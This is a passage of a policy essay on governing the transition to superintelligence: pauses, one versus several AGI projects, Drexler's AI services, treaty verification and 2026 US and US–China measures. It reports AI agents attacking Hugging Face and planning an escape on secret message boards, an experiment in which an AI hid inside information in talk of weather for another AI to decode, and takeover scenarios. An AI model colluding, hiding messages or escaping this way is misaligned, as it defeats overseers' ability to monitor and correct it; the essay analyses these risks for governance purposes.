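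Bostrom gives limited support to slowing down. He favors developing AGI quickly and then deploying it slowly, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause is most useful once developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. In many of his models, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

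The first half of that advice depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give them 1,400 years, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. Later models in the paper, which allow for caution and for safety progress, recommend waiting longer when the risk is high. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* nevertheless calls the paper accelerationist and that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

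A pause needs more central direction the longer it lasts. Bostrom compares three kinds. The leading developer can pause until a competitor catches up, which requires no new authority, but he estimates that present leads are a few months. A government can impose a longer pause on its own companies, though it may exempt military work and so push AI towards more destructive uses with less public oversight. A worldwide prohibition could last longest, but it could become permanent by default, and its enforcement machinery could become a tool of tyranny.

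The plans therefore overlap. Supporters of several powers could accept a pause of a few months without giving up their position, but a pause of ten years would require an authority strong enough to stop every major power. Slowing down can also change the destination. *Superintelligence 27* records Bostrom's view that a slower takeoff may help people control AI but makes a multipolar outcome more likely. He saw that as a disadvantage, while anyone who wants several powers would see it as a second benefit.

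### Whether the holder would give power back

The main objection to concentrating power first is that whoever holds decisive power must later choose to give it up. *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts its owner. It suggests that the design of such a project could be the highest-stakes constitutional question in history, and that having several projects could remove much of the worry.

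Suppose racing developers have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a single project would reduce it to 10 per cent. People who consider permanent rule by the project as bad as a disaster should prefer the project only if it has at least an 89 per cent chance of giving up its power (0.8/0.9). If they consider such rule half as good as a free world, the required chance is still 78 per cent. The case for concentrating power first is stronger if the race is more dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent in the race and 10 per cent under the project, a 56 per cent chance of giving up power would be enough, even for people who consider permanent rule as bad as a disaster.

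Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a single project could come to decide whether to share superintelligence with the rest of the world. Someone must decide what rules the first AGI follows, and the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say. If the AGI then improves rapidly into an aligned superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. It could share the technology, but this "would be the project's choice".

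Whether this happens depends on how fast AI progresses, how long the fast period lasts, and how much the project needs outsiders. If a project can make a hundredfold improvement within a month in its own data centres, foreign governments may barely have time to meet. If the same improvement takes three years and requires chips from several other countries, those governments can copy it, bargain for access or cut off supplies. In a slow transition, the first project is less likely to determine what follows, but the reason for having only one project is also weaker, because rivals have time to learn from one another's mistakes.

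The type of project matters as well. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can stop it. No higher authority can stop a government's project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain to get a copy of the AI. A group of allied governments would be harder to threaten, especially if it included the whole supply chain.

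*AGI and World Government* favours a project run by several governments because the members can stop any one of them from becoming autocratic. But the alliance would also leave fewer powerful countries outside to resist it, and the countries most able to check an abusive project would be the ones benefiting from it.

The essay's proposals try to limit the danger without giving every country an equal say:

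- A coalition of democracies should run the project, because the United States would probably refuse to submit to a worldwide democracy.
- The governing arrangement should expire after a fixed number of years, so that people can design a better one with AI's help.
- Each country should have a fixed number of votes, so that none can gain power by rapidly multiplying its human or digital population.
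- Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

The paper argues that going from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a fair point about diversity of views, but it will not satisfy people in the countries left out. They may also doubt the project's assurances, which it could break later if it had decisive power.

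An expiry date has the same weakness, because it binds the project only if someone can still enforce it when it arrives. A date that falls before the project is strong enough to ignore it would help, but might also end the project's monopoly before the dangerous step was over. The essay's proposals become more attractive if an AGI project might turn into a world government, though the essay doesn't claim they are best all things considered.

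### Should there be one Western project?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) examines the case for concentration on a smaller scale. Davidson and Hadshar, who treat "Western" as roughly equivalent to American, ask what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They consider the effects on racing, concentration of power and information security, and find that several of these effects could be either positive or negative.

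A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. The gain could be modest, because the government could regulate separate companies and because competition also gives them some reasons to be careful.

The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead and so leave more time to pause. Suppose the separate American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. If a merger cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would double from 6 months to 12. But if China responded with a merger of its own and needed only 22 months, the lead would shrink to 4.

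The merger might also fail to speed up the United States. Bureaucracy could slow the project, fewer independent teams could mean fewer new ideas, and China might try to obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even if the merger did lengthen the US lead, the government might not use that lead to slow down at the crucial moment. Slowing down would be harder for politicians if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

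Davidson and Hadshar are more confident about concentration of power. They think a single project would increase it and make a coup easier. The project would have more resources than any company has today, and no Western rivals with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to six.

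The government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by limiting the project's right to earn money or lobby politicians. But a powerful project might persuade the government to change these rules. By contrast, a company that competes for customers has to sell them good products or it will fail.

Merging projects could also improve or weaken information security, where the main concern is theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government security, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. It might also give spies more openings by being larger, as when a project with 1,000 staff replaces three companies with 100 each. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which is highly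 skilled and would have a stronger motive.

They call the overall question very unclear. Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the risk from concentrated power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Some people support a merger because they think one is inevitable and would rather design it early. Davidson and Hadshar disagree that it is inevitable. Rising training costs may reduce the number of projects without leaving only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the income and both cover their costs. Governments could also prevent one company from pulling too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for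 its best.

### Objections to their verdict

In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a critic applied Bostrom's urn to AI. Each project draws from an urn of possible AIs, some of which are misaligned. The critic argued that if destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, one bad draw can outweigh several good ones, so people should make as few draws as possible. An aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not have time to prevent a disaster. The critic added that any regulation strict enough to solve this would amount to centralisation.

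Davidson replied that one careful laboratory might save the rest by finding a way to align AI and sharing it, or by producing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson accepted that his argument could fail once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

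That concession affects when a government should centralise. If more projects help while AI is still fairly weak, a government that merges them early loses their separate attempts at alignment. But if a single bad system can decide the outcome later, the government has to take control before then. The best period to centralise might therefore be short and hard to recognise, and a government that waited for clear evidence could act too late.

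Another commenter compared the security of several projects to a chain that fails at its weakest link. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing one central project's weights, and a 33 per cent chance with each of three separate companies, the chance of at least one theft from the companies is about 70 per cent. Each company would have to reduce its own risk to about 21 per cent to bring the combined risk down to 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that any stolen model is equally useful. One of the two analysts answered that security only has to be good enough, not the best possible, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

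A critic argued that the security of merged and separate projects should be compared when their AI is equally capable, not on the same date. A merged project might attract more spies in 2027 only because its AI was better by then. If the AI were equally capable, the merged project would have better security, and thieves would have about the same reason to attack it. The reply was that a merger would signal to China that the United States considered AGI decisive, so China would try harder to steal even an equally capable model.

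John Wentworth thought the analysis had missed the most important effect of centralisation, that it would greatly slow progress. He blamed the slow development of nuclear fusion partly on governments that funded a few huge machines of one type instead of many small experiments. Others thought fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. If Wentworth is right about AI, a merger would give people more time to solve alignment, though bureaucracy is a clumsy way to gain that time. Stopping to study a warning sign might also be easier for a single project, because fewer people would have to agree.

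The conclusion depends heavily on the risk of an AI takeover, which the two analysts put below 10 per cent. If developers lose control of their AI, how they divided power among themselves matters little. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely should therefore give much more weight to the quality of the first AGI project. Even that wouldn't necessarily justify a merger, because a merger could make the race with China worse.

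### Their assumptions in late 2026

Two years after the analysis first appeared, the United States still has several leading developers and no merged project. Centralisation has therefore not proved inevitable so far.

The benefit of pooling computing power looks less certain. If five developers equally shared America's total, which is sixteen times China's, each would have about three times the Chinese total. Yet the best open-weight Chinese models are only months behind. This suggests that a merger might lengthen the lead by less than one would expect from its computing power, at least while Chinese developers can learn from American models and published ideas.

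The expectation that governments could regulate the worst of the racing has proved less accurate. Neither California's disclosure law nor the White House accord limits the speed of development. This strengthens the case for some kind of central control, but it supports a merger less strongly, because a government that has not managed to regulate several companies might also fail to run a single large project well.

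Developers need protection from their own AI agents as well as from thieves. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were already inside the developer's own systems. A central project would face the same danger, even with better protection against foreign spies.

Nobody has tested the prediction that a Western merger would make China speed up. If China isn't already racing, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, a merger could help start the race that the merger's supporters fear.

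Davidson's view of competition became less favourable. Later in the same discussion, his critic pointed out that companies had released models that plainly lied to users, and many customers had chosen them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers to reward safety, though he doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

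## Ways to manage a transition with several powers

If rival powers keep separate AI projects, they need a way to avoid racing, fighting or losing control of what they build, without putting one of them in charge. Some proposals would change how people design AI, so that there is no single all-purpose system to seize. Others rely on treaties, inspections or machines that enforce states' promises. By December 2026, governments had taken much more modest steps, most of which gave them more authority over their own companies.

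### AI as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can have superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent. His model, comprehensive AI services, consists of many separate systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can eventually do anything a single general AI could.

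AI would still speed up its own progress. Developers already use software to search for better network designs, and as they automate more of their work, each generation of tools helps them build the next one sooner. But the products don't need to rewrite themselves. A translation service, for example, doesn't need the tools for building AI, and its developers can test a finished version that won't change afterward.

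Using many AI services mainly guards against a takeover by one system. The services can also check one another, with some proposing designs and others criticising them or trying to break them. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how this might work on a large project. Competing models draw up plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out the parts within fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results.

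Drexler doubts that competition would force leaders to hand their biggest decisions to AI. He argues that although speed matters in tactics, quality matters more in strategy, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could offer it to a person as an option. In his production web scenario, Critch instead assumes that firms fall behind if they stop to consult people. Drexler's argument seems right for a yearly investment plan, but less clearly so for a company that faces thousands of important decisions a day.

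Drexler admits that the model doesn't remove the danger. Anyone with these AI services could use them to build a general agent, and he expects somebody to do so unless others actively prevent it. The motive may be money, since an agent that earns as much as it can without supervision is valuable to its owner, even if the economy doesn't need it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want agents, or about how far power would concentrate if only a few developers could afford the largest models.

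Drexler thinks developers can easily disrupt collusion among AIs by giving them different training and opposing roles. The OpenAI agents that planned an escape on secret message boards show that AIs can collude when nobody has arranged to prevent it, but they came from one developer, so they don't refute his claim. Still, today's models make correlated errors, which suggests that real variety would take effort.

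Drexler's model is also compatible with any number of powers. He accepts that a developer with better private tools could get far ahead of the others. One government could also own all the services. The services would make a takeover by AI less likely, but they would not prevent a takeover by humans.

### Abundance as a reason to share

Even if AI were well designed, states would still have their old reasons to compete. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous growth could weaken one of them, the struggle over resources. When two powers divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only what the other loses. If AI could multiply that stock a thousandfold, getting 90 per cent of it rather than half would matter much less than the risk of losing the growth in a war.

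Suppose that two equal powers can share the growth equally, or one can try to seize 90 per cent of everything. If the attempt fails, the war destroys the growth and leaves the attacker with what it has today. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of wealth is worth the same. If total resources grow by a factor of *g*, sharing makes each power *g* times as rich as now, and a successful seizure makes the attacker 1.8*g* times as rich. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above

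ln(*g*) / ln(1.8*g*).

| Growth in total resources | Chance of success that would justify an attempt |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 10 times | 80% |
| 100 times | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 92% |

Drexler acknowledges that the argument depends on states making a single decision about the whole expansion. Growing by 50 per cent 17 times also produces about a thousandfold increase, but a government that looked only one step ahead would face the 41 per cent threshold each time. At the usual world growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take two centuries, so leaders would have to believe that AI could bring it about within the period they plan for.

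Some goods also stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. Only one country can have the highest status, and Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Security is a further obstacle, because a state that received a tenth of the thousandfold total would be 200 times as rich as it is now but would live beside a rival nine times richer still. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* concludes that abundance gives states a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them safe.

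### Verified defence

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler illustrates the security problem with hypothetical payoffs for two powers. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could win or lose 100.

He thinks informed states that trust each other would cooperate. With these numbers, however, a state that is certain its rival will cooperate still gains 5 by betraying it. If an even race is worth 0 on average, racing is also the better response to a rival that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone doesn't solve it.

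Inspections might deter betrayal. If a rival has a probability *q* of detecting a betrayal in time, and the two then race on even terms, betrayal is worth 100 × (1 − *q*). That is less than 95, the value of cooperating, when *q* is above 5 per cent. But Drexler notes that his figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy. If a government valued domination at 200, inspections would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 52.5 per cent.

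Drexler expects advanced AI to design and mass-produce defences good enough to make attack pointless. Biology is the hardest case, since there may be no cure for some pathogens. He says AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and stop people from making the pathogen, though he concedes that such power immediately suggests a dystopia.

Under the "coercive" part of the proposal, a state that understands all this should press its rival to cooperate, mainly by warning that an unrestrained race could destroy them both. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that a military build-up can provide leverage. But the rival would find it hard to tell a build-up meant to secure cooperation from an ordinary bid for supremacy, so the pressure could speed up the race it was supposed to end.

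### "Gaming the Future"

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. It starts from the view that people and AIs will never agree on values, so they need institutions that let them cooperate anyway. People usually accept only exchanges they expect to benefit from, and property, contracts and prices already help billions of people work together. It proposes extending this system to AIs instead of building one benevolent AI to run the world.

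The Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes the American constitution as a model. The constitution's designers gave each official limited powers and set institutions against one another, rather than trying to create a perfect ruler. They accepted some delay to avoid tyranny.

Software engineers apply a similar rule in the operating-system core seL4, which lets each program reach only the data and devices it needs. An attacker who breaks into one program therefore doesn't gain access to the rest. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, systems secured this way withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

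AIs could also make agreements easier to reach. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes personal AIs that could look for partners around the clock, negotiate terms and check in advance whether the other side will keep its word, perhaps by reading the code of the other side's AI.

All this works only if AIs can't conspire unnoticed. *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which de Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose it, though it could discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the AI replied that there were clouds on the horizon, and a second AI decoded the warning. The chapter acknowledges that future AIs may deceive people in ways nobody can detect. People can cooperate partly because they are bad at hiding their motives, and AIs may be better at hiding theirs.

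Another chapter, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, proposes "multipolar active shields" against weapons that a few people could make. These are networks of sensors and machines that would find and stop attacks, much as white blood cells do. The parts would monitor one another as well as the public, and would have to be strong enough to overpower any part that went rogue. Encryption would protect some of the sensor data.

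The shields would serve the same purpose as Bostrom's worldwide surveillance without giving one government control of it. But they would still have to detect people making dangerous molecules in small laboratories, which, according to the chapter, would take almost unimaginable levels of surveillance. The chapter presents the shields as the least bad form of something people should resist if they can. Several powers would survive under this system, but ordinary people might have no more privacy than under a single power.

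### Limits on computing power

States could begin by monitoring the chips that train AI. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a good future in which countries agree to limit AI development and enforce the limits through verification built into the hardware. He gives humanity about a 25 to 30 per cent chance of achieving this, and expects an AI takeover by default.

A treaty might require states to declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips, monitor the electricity supply and rerun samples of the declared work. This would address both the race and the risk that a rival attacks because it fears a hidden project.

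Suppose the treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take 100,000 chips about 290 days. A state that had hidden 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years, so inspectors could safely miss a few small sites. But if better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the computing, the hidden chips would finish in about 290 days. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

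Random checks work well on declared chips. If 1 per cent of them are doing forbidden work, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. These checks cannot detect an undeclared data centre, which inspectors would have to find through chip sales, power lines or spies.

States would also fear that inspectors might steal their secrets. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests letting inspectors ask only approved questions, at agreed times and at a limited rate, while software removes sensitive details from the answers. *Welcome New Players* describes a version for companies, in which a developer runs agreed tests on its own machines and shares only the results.

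Under such a treaty, each state would keep its own chips and AI and give up only some uses of them. But verification can't stop a violation, so the other states would have to respond with sanctions, a renewed race or the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

### A machine that enforces the treaty

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, the American and Chinese AIs design a system called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Its overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, whatever orders anyone gives it later, so enforcement doesn't depend on either government's will. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering.

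A rising power then couldn't break its promises to a declining one, because the AI that ran its economy and army would refuse to help.

In the scenario's other ending, the AIs that design their successor, Consensus-1, are misaligned, so it serves their goals instead of people's and eventually wipes out humanity. Joint design protects each country from the other but doesn't protect people when both countries' AIs are misaligned. Governments that couldn't tell whether their own AIs were honest would be even less able to judge a system that those AIs had designed together.

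An enforcer that can overrule both governments is also a singleton, though one with a narrow role. The two states would stay independent in matters the treaty didn't cover. If they could change the treaty by mutual consent, they could use the enforcer to dominate everyone else, but if they couldn't, any mistake in the treaty would be permanent.

### Protection for middle powers

Most countries are unlikely to build superintelligence themselves. One plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan assumes that American companies are likely to build it, and that the United States could then dominate the world economy. For now, America needs these countries' chips and diplomatic support in its rivalry with China. Under the plan, they would offer that help in exchange for access to the best AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, with comparable access for their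 armed forces. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to turn to China.

Access to American AI might be enough to keep other countries important. AI creates wealth in combination with factories, brands and people who know an industry, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20 per cent of the gains from AI, and 70 per cent of the rest went to people abroad, other countries would receive 56 per cent of the total. That share would shrink if American robots and AIs also supplied the factories and expertise.

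If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, the middle powers would ask it to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still become much richer than everybody else. In return for accepting these limits, the United States would get other countries' economic cooperation, and those countries would have less reason to threaten American data centres.

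The refusal would be hard to make permanent. A later president could order engineers to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, or could bomb the data centres it ran on. A binding arrangement would have to survive all of these, so an AI would permanently hold more military power than the American government. Foreign inspectors would need to know how developers had trained the AI and also judge who would win if people tried to remove it, which is more like predicting the outcome of a civil war.

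Control would more likely pass to the AI gradually, with no clear moment when people lost the ability to take it back. Meanwhile, the middle powers' bargaining position would weaken, so they have reason to make smaller requests now. They could ask the United States to publish the rules its government's AI follows, or to build military AI that obeys international law. Such rules might not survive a determined president, but they would make it harder to carry out a sudden order to coerce an ally in secret.

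The plan protects middle powers but doesn't make them poles, because their safety would depend on a machine in another country. The threat to turn to China is also dangerous, because the balance between the United States and China could shift very quickly if several chip-making countries changed sides, and the bargaining model predicts war under those conditions.

### Shared projects

Countries could instead build the most powerful AI together. The kind of joint project Forethought describes would end the race among its members, but it could become the single power that outsiders fear. Drexler mentions a looser option, in which organisations hold complementary abilities, so each depends on the others and can see part of what they do.

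Several powers could share control of an AI system. One country might make the chips and another run the data centres, while five members each hold part of the key to the trained model, with any four parts enough to use it. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the model, the chance that at least four would want to is about 0.05 per cent. Close allies' intentions would not be independent, though, and anyone who copied the unlocked model would no longer need the key.

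*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a way to keep a model encrypted even while other organisations train it on their own data. The owner would keep control, and the others could not steal the model. The method isn't yet practical for large AI systems, so for now a shared project would have to rely more on guards, contracts and the members' need for one another.

### American rules in 2026

None of these designs was in force by December 2026. In the United States, the most important changes concerned the government's power over domestic developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. This would give officials time to look for dangerous abilities, but it would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

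Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has in practice created a licensing system for AI models, although its order says that no licence is required. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

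Both descriptions are partly right. The order doesn't require companies to ask permission, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to ask. Under an open licensing law, companies would at least know what standard they had to meet. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), as of early November the administration would not disclose how the framework works. The arrangement therefore concentrates authority in the executive branch and makes it hard for anyone else to judge how officials use it.

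Congress was considering more formal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | sets no binding federal safety standards |
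| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the race between laboratories because it could slow all of them at once. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in Gan's example racing laboratories go from automated engineering to superhuman science in 18 months. All three proposals would leave several companies in business, but those companies would no longer make the final decisions about their strongest models, and none of the proposals could slow a laboratory in China.

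State laws are less intrusive and require companies to disclose more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers, the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

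These laws preserve a field of independent developers and help outsiders to compare them, but they don't limit the speed of development.

### Whether laboratories may agree to slow down

Laboratories could also agree to restrain one another, which would need no new authority. Competition law is an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Agreeing to delay stronger models would limit what they sell, even if the purpose was safety.

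On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

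They may both be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can publish a test for dangerous behaviour or warn one another about a security flaw without restricting anyone's sales. An agreement on the speed of development would restrict sales, but it would also do the most to stop the race. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could protect the exchange of safety research, but it might not protect a joint slowdown from private lawsuits.

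The leading companies could use a broad antitrust exemption to hold back newcomers or raise prices in the name of safety. They could avoid needing an exemption by asking the government to impose the same limit on everyone, but the government would then decide how fast each company could develop AI. An exemption that required companies to publish their agreements, and covered only limits that outsiders could check, would leave more of the decision with the companies.

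### What Washington and Beijing agreed

A slowdown in one country would last longer if its main rival joined in. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*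 (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Even if that promise were put in writing, it would be hard to verify. A satellite can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it in half a second. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, but both countries would have to give up more.

The incident channel is less ambitious and could be useful sooner. If an American AI broke into a Chinese power company during a badly configured test, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. Without inspections, though, Beijing would have to rely on Washington's account.
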